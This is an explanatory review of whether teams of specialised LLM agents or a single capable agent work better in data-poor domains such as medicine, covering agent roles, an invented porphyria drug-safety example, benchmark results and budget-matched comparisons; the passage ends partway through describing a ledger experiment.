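# Multi-agent and single-agent LLM systems in specialised domains with little data

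## Agents, roles and domains with few examples

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Such models tend to do best on subjects that people have written a lot about, and specialised fields often offer much less, perhaps only a handful of worked cases, data on a few dozen patients or a manual that was never put online. A developer in such a field can give the whole task to one model or split it among several copies, so that one searches the literature, another reasons about what the search found and a third checks the result. The second approach is called a multi-agent system, and researchers disagree about whether it works better.

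Much of the testing has been in medicine, where developers can copy the way human specialists already divide the work. Teams vary widely in size. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a system for answering medical questions, has three agents. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal (computer-checkable) proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### From a language model to an agent

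On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. The input is the model's context, and its maximum length is the context window. A developer creates an agent by running the model in a loop. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a task as text, plans, acts, observes the result, and plans again.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with a rare muscle disease can safely have a certain anaesthetic. The model writes a search query. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. The model then writes either another query or an answer. The search engine is a tool, and a patient-record database or a drug-interaction checker could also be tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the model as the engine and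 the software around it as scaffolding, and points out that a system with language-model parts is not automatically an agent.

The distinction between an agent and a workflow is partly a matter of taste. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, defines workflows as systems in which the developer's code fixes the steps, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own steps. Medical papers often use the term "agent" more loosely. *SEMA-RAG* defines an agent as the shared model plus a role prompt and an input, which could be one step in a workflow by Anthropic's definition. A paper that reports a team of agents may therefore describe a short, fixed sequence of model calls.

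### One agent with many tools, or several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus", meaning that one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. An agent with many tools, such as search engines and databases, is still one agent, because its actions and their results all go into the same running record. A model that criticises and rewrites its own draft is also one agent, because it does both in one context. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that this self-reflection does not count as collaboration between agents.

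A multi-agent system has two or more model instances with separate contexts, which exchange messages to do one task. Many such systems use subagents, which Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) defines as agents with their own context window, tools and instructions, under a coordinator. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent toolkit, a subagent gets its own instructions, the task prompt that the parent agent wrote for it, its tools, and any shared project notes. It does not get the parent's conversation history or the results of the parent's searches. The parent gets only the subagent's final message, even if the subagent went through dozens of files.

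In the anaesthetic example, if the main agent's prompt leaves out that the patient is a child, the searching agent works without that information. If the searching agent leaves an odd case report out of its summary, the report never reaches the main agent. But the narrow channel is deliberate, because it keeps the main agent's context free of clutter. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's 2025 account of its own research system, said the key benefit was that every sub-task has a fresh window, so the whole system can process far more text than one window holds. The design also uses more tokens, the units in which developers count model use, each about three quarters of an English word. In the Anthropic figures that Willison quoted, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many as chats.

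Some systems are hard to classify as single-agent or multi-agent. TxAgent, which supports decisions about drug treatment, has more than 200 specialised tools, and its developers present it as one agent. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, consider it a multi-agent system internally, since separate modules predict chemical properties, simulate pathways and scan the literature. They describe a continuum between single-agent and multi-agent systems. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, the classification would depend on whether a single loop controls all the modules, not on how many there are.

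*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for fairly comparing agent teams with single models, gives a sharper test of whether a system is multi-agent. It defines a thread as a sequence of model calls in which each call reads only the original task and that thread's own earlier output. A system is multi-agent if at least one call reads the output of another thread. Anyone with the system's code can check whether it meets this definition.

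### Four roles

When a system has several contexts, developers in specialised fields usually decide what goes into each by giving every agent a job. GPCR-Nexus, which Spieser and colleagues describe, answers pharmacological questions about G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of proteins that many drugs act on. A planning agent splits the question into sub-queries for either a literature search or a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things). Other agents run the searches in parallel. A reviewer filters and cross-checks the results, and a synthesiser writes the answer with its supporting evidence.

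**Retrieval.** A retrieval agent receives a query, or the material from which to write one, and returns passages of text. The amount of material varies. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), the retrieval step receives the question, the answer options, the reasoning so far and the provisional answer. In one version it also receives a critique of that answer from a "Challenger" agent. It searches medical textbooks and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and returns sixteen passages per query. In early trials these passages distracted the reasoning agent, so the developers added a curator agent that condenses them into five to eight points of evidence.

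**Research.** A research agent takes a question and returns findings, whereas a retrieval agent returns passages for a query. The research agent has to decide what to look up and in what order, and work out what the sources show when taken together. *DeepER-Med* (2026), a system for medical literature research, starts with a plan that breaks the question into sub-questions, ranging from basic concepts to the relations among them. For each sub-question, it chooses between searching the literature directly and following links in a knowledge graph.

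A verifier judges another agent's output before anything else uses it. In the version that Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes, the verifier either accepts a draft or returns it with feedback, and the agent that wrote it tries again until the draft passes or the attempts run out. According to the guide, a verifier is only as good as its criteria. If it is told only to check whether the output is good, it will approve almost anything.

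**Synthesis.** A synthesis agent receives the other agents' outputs and writes the answer the user sees. Unless the developer also gives it the original sources, it has only the other agents' reports of the evidence, even when it has to choose between reports that conflict.

An agent's role can consist of separate instructions, tools, material or a separate model, and some of these are more useful than others. The three agents in *SEMA-RAG* interpret the question, explore the evidence and settle the answer. All three run on the same underlying model (the backbone model) and differ only in their prompts. A search tool or a private database can provide knowledge of cardiology that the model lacks, whereas a prompt to act as a cardiologist may well change what the model attends to but adds no such knowledge.

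### How the agents fit together

Four arrangements cover most of the multi-agent systems in the medical literature. In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, each on the output of the one before it. In an orchestrator-worker system, one agent assigns parts of the task to the others and combines their results. In a debate, agents answer separately, then read and criticise one another's answers before the system settles on one. In a vote, several copies of a model answer independently, and the system takes the most common answer.

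The orchestrator's practical advantage is that it can treat other agents as workers rather than peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which draws on experiments with groups of Claude agents, found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Those experiments were not medical, but the distinction applies to medical systems too.

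Researchers disagree on whether voting over a model's repeated answers is a multi-agent method. Spieser and colleagues list it among the strategies open to an agent team. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test it is a single-agent method, because no thread receives another's output. Kim and colleagues count their "Independent" teams as multi-agent even though the agents work without contact, but their system joins the outputs together and takes no vote. The same gain from asking a model five times can therefore be counted as evidence for multi-agent systems in one study and for single-agent systems in another.

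### Three ways to be short of data

"Little data" can mean few demonstrations, few labelled cases or little published text, and each shortage blocks a different way of adapting a model to a field.

The easiest way to adapt a model is through its prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only instructions and the case at hand. In few-shot prompting, it also gets a few demonstrations, which are sample cases with correct answers. It can pick up the format and the standard from these without any change to the model. A hospital cancer panel that wants case summaries in its house style may have two approved summaries to show, and a school with a new marking scheme for reflective essays may have four marked essays. This is the mildest kind of shortage, since an expert can write more examples in an afternoon.

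Fine-tuning changes a model's internal parameters by continuing its training on cases with known answers, commonly hundreds or thousands of them. There are too few cases for this when an inherited disease has forty confirmed patients, or when a type of turbine blade has cracked in service eleven times. One partial solution is to reduce the need for large annotated datasets. *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites recent work that does this by using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach models to search while they reason. Fine-tuning can also be combined with a team of agents. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning several models on medical material, then building a system in which an orchestrator coordinates an agent that searches PubMed and another that validates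 the clinical reasoning.

A shortage of labelled cases hurts testing as much as training. If a system answers 80% of thirty test cases correctly, the margin of error is about fourteen percentage points, so thirty cases are too few to reliably distinguish it from a system that is right 90% of the time. The fields where people most want to know whether a team of agents beats a single agent may have too few cases to test it.

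Thin coverage in published text is a different problem because it affects what the model learned during training. A hospital's antibiotic policy depends on which bacteria resist which drugs locally, and it may exist only on the hospital's own network. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than two hundred speakers, has almost no presence on the web. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the context before the model answers. *SEMA-RAG* describes this as two steps, in which a retriever turns the question Q into a set of passages C, and the model then picks the answer with the highest probability given both Q and C. Retrieval works for a grammar of Kalamang, and for the antibiotic policy if the hospital connects the system to it, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has written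 down.

Medicine as a whole has plenty of text. PubMed indexes tens of millions of papers, and there are large banks of examination questions with answers. But text is scarce on rare diseases, local practice and new treatments, and a good score on examination questions is weak evidence that a system performs well in these areas.

### Where researchers disagree

Spieser and colleagues argue that teams of agents, each with its own expertise and tools, can check one another's work and solve biomedical problems that no single all-purpose model handles well. Their review gave priority to studies that reported such gains, which made it likely to favour teams. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that one agent that makes full use of its context does at least as well as a team for the same amount of reasoning, because messages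 between agents can lose information and cannot add any. Kim and colleagues compared five architectures and conclude that the better choice depends on the task. Teams did better on work that splits into parallel parts and worse on work where each step depends on the last.

Comparisons between multi-agent and single-agent systems are disputed partly because teams use more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a team of K agents running for T rounds makes roughly K times T model calls, so five agents in two rounds make about ten calls where a single agent might make one. If the team performs better, the extra computation may be the reason. A matched-budget comparison gives both sides the same allowance, usually in tokens, but many published comparisons do not match budgets.

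The disagreement is about four questions that experiments can address. Can specialised roles make up for a lack of examples in a field? Do teams of agents answer medical questions more accurately than one model? Are they better at diagnosing patients and handling clinical work? When one agent makes a mistake, does a verifier catch it before it reaches the final answer?

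## The case for dividing the work among specialised agents

Supporters of agent teams often start with the example of a hospital. A neurologist who wants to prescribe for a patient with a rare disease asks a pharmacist, who looks the drug up, and someone senior reads the plan before treatment begins. Spieser and colleagues, who make this case for language models, add that coordination between agents increasingly determines how well a team performs. The argument combines several mechanisms, each of which depends on the task having a particular property.

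### How dividing the work could help

The simplest argument is that dividing the work gives each agent less irrelevant material to read. A single agent that has searched for a long time still has all its dead ends in its context, such as rejected search results, half a drug monograph and an early wrong guess. A fresh agent with one question and three relevant passages has much less to distract it. Dividing the work should therefore help when most of the accumulated material is irrelevant to the next step, and when whoever writes the hand-off can tell which parts are relevant. Spieser and colleagues describe a partial remedy for bad hand-offs, a shared store of findings that every agent can query. An agent can then look up whether a patient has a certain symptom without rereading the whole record. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested a version of the argument by giving agents growing batches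 of clinical tasks.

Specialisation also lets a developer tailor tools and instructions to one job. An agent whose only tool is a drug database can have a full page of instructions on how to query it. In GPCR-Nexus, the multi-agent system that answers questions about drug receptors, one agent searches a curated knowledge graph, and Spieser and colleagues credit this search with reducing factual errors. The benefit depends on whether the tool supplies information the model lacks, or whether a single agent with every tool would choose badly among them.

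Dividing the work also lets a separate agent check the answer. When a model reviews its own answer, the reasoning that produced it is still in the context, and the model may simply repeat it. A verifier with a separate context can start from the claim and the evidence. This catches mistakes only if judging an answer is easier than producing one and the verifier does not make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the answer. The second condition is hard to meet when both agents run on the same model, and verifiers also make mistakes of their own.

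Several agents can follow different lines of inquiry at once if those lines are independent. One agent can look up how the body breaks down a drug while another looks for reports from patients who have taken it. A diagnosis in which each test result determines the next test can't be divided this way. Parallel work saves time but not tokens. Spieser and colleagues report that teams use 15 to 50 times as many tokens as standalone models.

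The remaining argument is that people can inspect the work. If agents pass each other written outputs, a pharmacist can read the passages one agent found and the claims another rejected. Spieser and colleagues recommend LangGraph, a software framework that stores intermediate results and allows only the steps the developer has defined. Developers can replay a run or pause it until a person approves the work. All this helps only if someone reads the record and the record shows what determined the answer.

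### Is oxcarbazepine safe in acute intermittent porphyria?

An invented case illustrates the four roles. A neurologist wants to know whether oxcarbazepine, a common antiepileptic drug, is safe for a 29-year-old woman with acute intermittent porphyria who has started to have seizures. In this inherited disease, one of the enzymes the liver uses to make haem (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin and of many liver enzymes) has too little capacity. *Guide to drug porphyrogenicity prediction and drug prescription in the acute porphyrias* (Thunell, Pomp and Brun, 2007) attributes attacks to a sudden overload of that enzyme. Some drugs cause this overload by speeding up the first step of haem production, which controls the rate of the whole process. Attacks can be life-threatening and can themselves cause seizures, so the wrong antiepileptic drug could make the patient worse.

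The research agent receives the question and the relevant facts about the patient. It breaks the question into smaller ones: how porphyria specialists rate the drug, whether patients with the disease have taken it, and whether there is a safer alternative. It sends these to the retrieval agent as queries.

The retrieval agent receives only the queries and returns passages with their sources. It doesn't need to know the patient's age. The best source it could find would be the drug database of the Norwegian Porphyria Centre (Napos). According to Napos' *About the Database*, experts assess each drug from clinical experience, published case reports and theory, and their assessments involve some uncertainty. In the entry *N03AF02*, they rate the antiepileptic oxcarbazepine as probably porphyrinogenic (likely to provoke attacks) because it makes the liver produce more of two drug-processing enzymes,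 though the entry also records one patient who took it without trouble. In *N03AX14*, they rate levetiracetam, another antiepileptic, as probably not porphyrinogenic, and the entry records six uneventful uses.

The search also returns two less convenient passages. *Management of provoked seizure*, a set of clinical recommendations from 2011, lists oxcarbazepine as relatively safe in porphyria. *Eslicarbazepine acetate is porphyrogenic and should be used with caution* (Ma and Bonkovsky, 2022) reports that eslicarbazepine, a close chemical relative of oxcarbazepine, was porphyrinogenic in a laboratory test.

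The research agent reads the passages and returns claims, each with the passage that should support it. Suppose it returns the four claims below, two of which are wrong. The verifier receives the claims and the passages, but none of the research agent's reasoning, and checks the claims against the passages one at a time.

| Research agent's claim | Source passage | Verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
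| Napos rates oxcarbazepine as probably porphyrinogenic. | Napos gives this rating, with enzyme induction as the reason. | Supported |
| A laboratory study found oxcarbazepine porphyrinogenic. | Ma and Bonkovsky report this for eslicarbazepine. | Wrong drug, return for correction |
| Published sources agree that oxcarbazepine is unsafe. | *Management of provoked seizure* lists it as relatively safe. | Contradicted, return for correction |
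| Six patients with acute porphyria have taken levetiracetam without trouble. | Napos lists six such reports. | Supported |

This check is best suited to errors like the eslicarbazepine mistake. The two drugs have similar names and chemistry, and a reader could not detect the swap from a fluent final answer alone. A verifier with the passage at hand only has to compare the two drug names.

The research agent corrects the two claims, the verifier accepts them, and the synthesis agent receives the corrected findings with their passages. The synthesis agent must now handle a real disagreement between sources. Napos (2024) advises using drugs with oxcarbazepine's rating only if the benefit probably outweighs the risk, and only with special follow-up. The 2011 recommendation in favour of oxcarbazepine rests on class IV evidence, the weakest grade, and offers levetiracetam as another option. So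 the sources conflict on oxcarbazepine but agree on levetiracetam. A good answer would mention the conflict and advise the neurologist to avoid oxcarbazepine if possible, consider levetiracetam and consult a porphyria centre.

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from single patients. *Posttraumatic epilepsy and acute intermittent porphyria* (1978) describes a patient who had apparent porphyria attacks on both phenytoin and carbamazepine, then took clonazepam for seven months without attacks or seizures. The University of Cape Town's *Safety of Anticonvulsants* lists clonazepam among the safest choices, partly because of reports like this. Yet *Management of provoked seizure* includes benzodiazepines, clonazepam's drug class, among the drugs that can bring on an attack. A verifier can confirm that a claim matches its source passage, but it can't determine which passage is right, and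 adding agents doesn't provide more patient data.

### MedAgents and MDAgents

The early teams of medical agents relied much less on tools. Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *MedAgents*, wanted to draw out medical knowledge that a model already has but does not use under ordinary prompting. Their system shows the model an exam question and asks which specialties it calls for. It usually recruits five specialists for the question and two for the answer options. Each specialist is the same model with a different role prompt, and each writes an analysis. Another call to the model condenses the analyses into a report. The specialists vote on the report, and any who vote no propose changes. The system revises the report and repeats the vote until everyone agrees or five rounds have passed. A final call to the model picks an answer.

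Tang and colleagues tested this on nine sets of medical questions, with a sample of 300 from each. Using GPT-4 and no worked examples, the team of agents averaged 86.7%. Also without worked examples, GPT-4 averaged 80.6% when answering directly and 83.0% with the best single-model method. The strongest single-model baseline came closer to the team, at 85.4%, but it gave GPT-4 a few worked examples with their reasoning. It also used self-consistency, which here meant sampling five answers and taking the most common one.

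With GPT-3.5, six agents from different specialties scored 64.1% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, while six agents from the same specialty scored 59.2%. On questions from Indian entrance exams, the gap was only about one point. Each score has a margin of error of more than five points, so these results at most suggest that using different specialties helps.

In an ablation that added the system's parts one at a time, accuracy on MedQA rose from 55% with step-by-step prompting to 62% with the specialists' analyses, 65% with the summary, and 67% with the discussion and voting. Most of the gain therefore came before the specialists had discussed anything. Tang and colleagues also reviewed 40 wrong answers and traced 77% to missing or misapplied medical knowledge, which role prompts on a shared model had not supplied.

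*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) keeps the recruited specialists but drops the fixed team. A moderator agent sorts each question by difficulty. An easy question goes to a single primary-care agent, whose prompt includes three worked examples. A moderate one goes to a multidisciplinary team that discusses it over several rounds, and if the members disagree, the moderator reads the discussion and gives each of them feedback. A hard one goes through several teams in sequence, from initial assessment to final review, and each team passes on a written report. The three routes took on average about 15 seconds, 96 seconds and nearly four minutes.

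MDAgents came first on seven of ten benchmarks, all but one of which were run with GPT-4. On MedQA it scored 88.7%, against 83.9% for the best single-model method, which was again self-consistency. MedAgents, the older team method, scored 79.1%, lower than a single model that answered several times. Kim, Park and colleagues report their gains as statistically significant, but each benchmark had only 50 questions, so any one score has a margin of error of roughly ten points. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, another team method beat MDAgents by almost five points.

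MDAgents adds the finding that the largest teams did worse than the middle-sized one when they handled every text question. Accuracy was 64.2% when every question took the easy route, 71.6% when they all went to the moderate team, 65.8% when they all went through the full sequence of teams, and 81.2% when the moderator sorted them. The easy route seems to be a poor stand-in for a good single agent, since plain prompting of GPT-4 averaged about 71% on the six text benchmarks. With three agents, MDAgents used about nine model calls, compared with about 20 for MedAgents and six for self-consistency.

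Outside knowledge and feedback both improved the system further. A tool that searches medical texts raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 75.2%, the moderator's review alone raised it to 77.6%, and the two together raised it to 80.3%. The combined gain is 8.5 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives it as 11.8%, which is relative to the 71.8% baseline.

### Personas, contexts and models

People use "specialist" for very different kinds of agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls a team homogeneous if its agents share one model and have similar abilities and information, and heterogeneous if they differ in model, function or access to information. In practice, specialisation has three levels. The weakest is a persona, a line in the prompt such as "You are a cardiologist". A stronger form gives the agent its own context and tools, and the strongest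 also gives it a different model.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023; revised in 2024 with newer models) tested personas on their own. It tried 162 of them, both occupations and relationships such as "mother", on 2,410 factual questions with open models from four families. None significantly improved accuracy compared with using no persona, and some reduced it. Personas from the question's field did slightly better than the others. Choosing the best persona for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

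Later studies complicate this, but they do not show that personas add knowledge. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference and occasionally lowered performance, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, a short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. But personas improved the models' writing and their extraction of information from text, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas strengthen what a model learned from being trained to follow instructions, including tone, format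 and caution, but interfere with its recall of facts. Their six models were small or mid-sized, so the drop in accuracy may be a different size in today's best models.

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or go to an emergency department. An emergency doctor or nurse persona raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on primary-care cases. A plausible reading is that the persona makes a model readier to choose emergency care without changing its medical knowledge. That would help with suspected strokes, which made up the emergency cases, and hurt with minor complaints.

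Choosing the persona carefully makes little difference to accuracy. In *LLM Agents Factory*, Belov, Kovtun and colleagues (2026) built a library of over 20,000 agent profiles and gave the same model the closest match for each question. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 81.9% without a profile to 82.3% with a retrieved one, and stayed at 68.5% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. When a model wrote the profile on the spot, the scores fell to 80.9% and 64.9%.

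None of this counts much against the porphyria team, which does not depend on personas. Its retrieval agent is useful because it can search Napos, and its verifier because it starts without the research agent's reasoning. Neither would be much less useful without the words "You are an expert pharmacist" in its prompt. The same is true of later systems such as Microsoft's diagnostic panel, whose agents have tasks such as challenging the leading diagnosis.

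Using a different model for each role could help, mainly with checking, because the models may have different blind spots. It can also cost less. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a search team used a 7-billion-parameter model as its top-level verifier and a 3-billion-parameter model for searching and answering. It performed almost as well as a team that used the larger model in every role, and its API cost was 41.8% lower. But *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that assigning models to debate roles at random sometimes beat using one model for every role and sometimes did worse, so a developer needs to know which model suits which role.

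### Separate drafting and checking in actuarial exams

Outside medicine, *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) combines all three strengths in a system that writes exam questions for actuaries. Actuaries calculate insurance and pension risks, and good exam questions for them are slow and expensive to write. One agent, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafts a question, the correct answer and an explanation from a learning objective and notes on Wikipedia articles. Another writes three wrong answers, each meant to reflect a particular misconception. A verifier on a different company's model, OpenAI's o3, writes no content. It passes or fails the draft and reports any ambiguity, missing assumption or conflict with the notes. The drafting agent gets one attempt at a repair, and the verifier checks the result.

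The verifier flagged about three in five drafts and just under half of the sets of wrong answers. About three-quarters of the flagged drafts passed after one repair, and around one in six of all drafts remained flagged as failures. Schmidt reports that the verifier's initial flag rates were much higher than those in preliminary trials where the drafting model checked its own work, and concludes that a model is a poor auditor of its own output. He also values the design because its prompts are short and a person can audit its verdicts.

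The numbers fit the argument for independent checking, but an over-strict verifier would also flag many drafts, and the same verifier judged whether each repair had worked. The verifier also differed from the agent that wrote the drafts in context, instructions and model, so the flag rates cannot show which of these differences mattered.

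## The case for a single capable agent

Tran and Kiela claim that a single agent does at least as well as a team using the same amount of compute, and they support this with a proof and an experiment. The proof assumes conditions that real models only partly meet.

### What a message can lose

Y is the correct answer, and C is the full context a single agent has when it answers, including the question, any documents and its own reasoning so far. In a team, the agent that writes the final answer may see only the other agents' messages, M. Those agents wrote M from C, so M is a function of C, M = g(C). The function g can be random, since a model may summarise the same file differently each time.

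Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures in bits how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose exactly one of four antiepileptic drugs is safe for a patient, and each is equally likely to be the safe one before anyone opens her file. The identity of the safe drug, Y, then has two bits of uncertainty. If the file, C, identifies the safe drug, I(Y;C) is 2 bits. Now suppose an agent reads the file and sends a message, M, saying only that the safe drug is one of the two newer ones. Whoever reads the message still has two candidates, so I(Y;M) is 1 bit. A reader with only the message can do no better than guess correctly half the time, while a reader with the file can always choose the safe drug.

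A message that named the drug would have kept both bits. But no message M written from the file C alone can contain more information about the answer Y than the file does. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory: I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

More bits do not always mean fewer mistakes, so Tran and Kiela prove the claim about errors separately. Someone who has C can copy any method of answering from M by writing the message the team would have written and then applying the method to it. The copy makes mistakes at the same rate, so the lowest error rate possible with C can't be higher than the lowest possible with M.

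This argument applies to the best possible reader of C, which a language model is not. A model can overlook a relevant fact even when every relevant fact is in its context. It can also improve by working longer on the same facts, which an ideal reader would not need to do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for teams whose agents all receive the same evidence. Messages add no information in such a team, but writing and reading them is one way to use computation, and the theorem does not establish whether it is a better way than asking the model several times.

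The proof also assumes that M contains nothing beyond C. If a retrieval agent searches the Napos drug database and finds a rating that was not in C, its message carries new evidence and the inequality no longer applies. Much of the useful work in the porphyria example was retrieval of this kind. But a single agent could run the same search, so a fair test gives both sides the same tools. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a theorem by Ao and colleagues that, without new signals from outside, no network of agents can beat one ideal decision-maker with the same information. A team has a clearer advantage when no single agent can have all of C, for example because the records exceed any context window or because two hospitals are not allowed to share them.

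If one agent can see all the evidence, splitting it among several can make answers much less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a choice among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. One copy that saw all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, against 23,604 for the debate. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out one or both of its criteria favouring the right candidate. The task is artificial and a stronger model would probably share its evidence better, but the inequality allows for this kind of loss.

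Tran and Kiela accept that real models use long contexts imperfectly, and they extend the theory to cover a single agent that in effect works from a damaged version of C, with some facts missing or buried. The inequality guarantees that C contains at least as much as M, but not that the damaged version does. More damage can only raise the lowest error rate the single agent can achieve, and past some point, which the theory does not specify, a team whose messages contain the right facts may do better.

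### Five teams with the same thinking budget

The experiment used multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts. To name the capital of the country where a film's director was born, for example, a model must first identify the director and then the country. Tran and Kiela took the questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only the four-hop questions from MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Each model graded its own answers against the correct ones.

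The budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They excluded prompts and final answers, which slightly favours the teams because their agents also have to read one another's messages.

The single agent had the whole budget for one call. Each team had to divide it:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, one agent does each step, and an aggregator writes the answer.
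- **Subtasks:** agents work on separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver all receive the full question, and an aggregator combines their work. This is the closest to the medical teams.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

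The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
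| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average score, though at 10,000 tokens it leads three of the teams by less than a point. Even this close comparison favours the teams, because the budget was a ceiling and the single agent usually used far fewer tokens than it allowed. On FRAMES with Qwen3 and a ceiling of 10,000, the single agent scored 26.3% using about 1,300 tokens, while the roles team scored 27.1% using about 4,850.

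With a budget of 100 tokens, most of the teams scored higher than the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens leave no room for useful reasoning in either design. Part of the gap also comes from unequal token use on Gemini, where Google treats the budget setting as a guide, not a hard limit. On FRAMES, at a nominal 100 tokens, the sequential team on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% with 281 reported tokens, while the single agent scored 36.8% with 84. On the two open models, where the limit held, the sequential team led by one to three points.

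Tran and Kiela report in their summary that the single agent was best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. But their tables show an exception with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the plain single agent by about three points or more at every budget. They also tried a longer prompt that asked the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering. This closed the gap at 2,000 tokens (44.9% against 44.8% for debate) but not at 1,000 (41.4% against 44.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the four models and MuSiQue was the harder set of questions, so I don't expect the exception to matter less for better models.

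The models' reasoning gives some idea of why each design fails. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In those 72 cases, the team had usually considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. The team's reasoning had often drifted away from the question in the 124 cases it got wrong, and in 23 of them it had included the correct answer but lost it before the end. The single agent lost the correct answer in the same way in 9 of the 72.

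Tran and Kiela also removed the budget and compared the single agent with the sequential team on five versions of Gemini. The single agent scored higher on all five, though mostly by less than a percentage point. On the newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it scored 49.1% and the team scored 48.9%. Whether the gains from using a team shrink as models improve bears on the view that the task determines which approach works better.

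### Damaged contexts and long ones

To test the prediction about damaged contexts, Tran and Kiela ran Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens and corrupted the model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. They deleted words, masked them, replaced tokens with random ones or inserted irrelevant sentences. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team 22.9%. With 30% of the tokens replaced, the single agent led by 24.3% to 21.7%, but with 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. The team also led by about one point under heavy masking. The single agent stayed slightly ahead even at 70% deletion and with as many as 30 irrelevant sentences inserted.

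Multi-agent systems overtook the single agent only after severe damage of an unusual kind, such as replacing most tokens with random ones, which real medical records don't resemble. Of the four kinds of damage, adding irrelevant sentences comes closest to a long, cluttered patient file, and there the single agent never lost its lead. However, the experiment damaged the reasoning and left the question intact, so it is weak evidence about how well a model can find three relevant lines in a hundred pages.

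Anchan and Sen tested length more directly. The task was to keep a running balance for a ledger of 20, 50 or 100 transactions, each adding about 400 tokens to the context. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number. A single agent kept everything in one growing context. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a short note for the next agent. Both setups ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, at its low reasoning setting.

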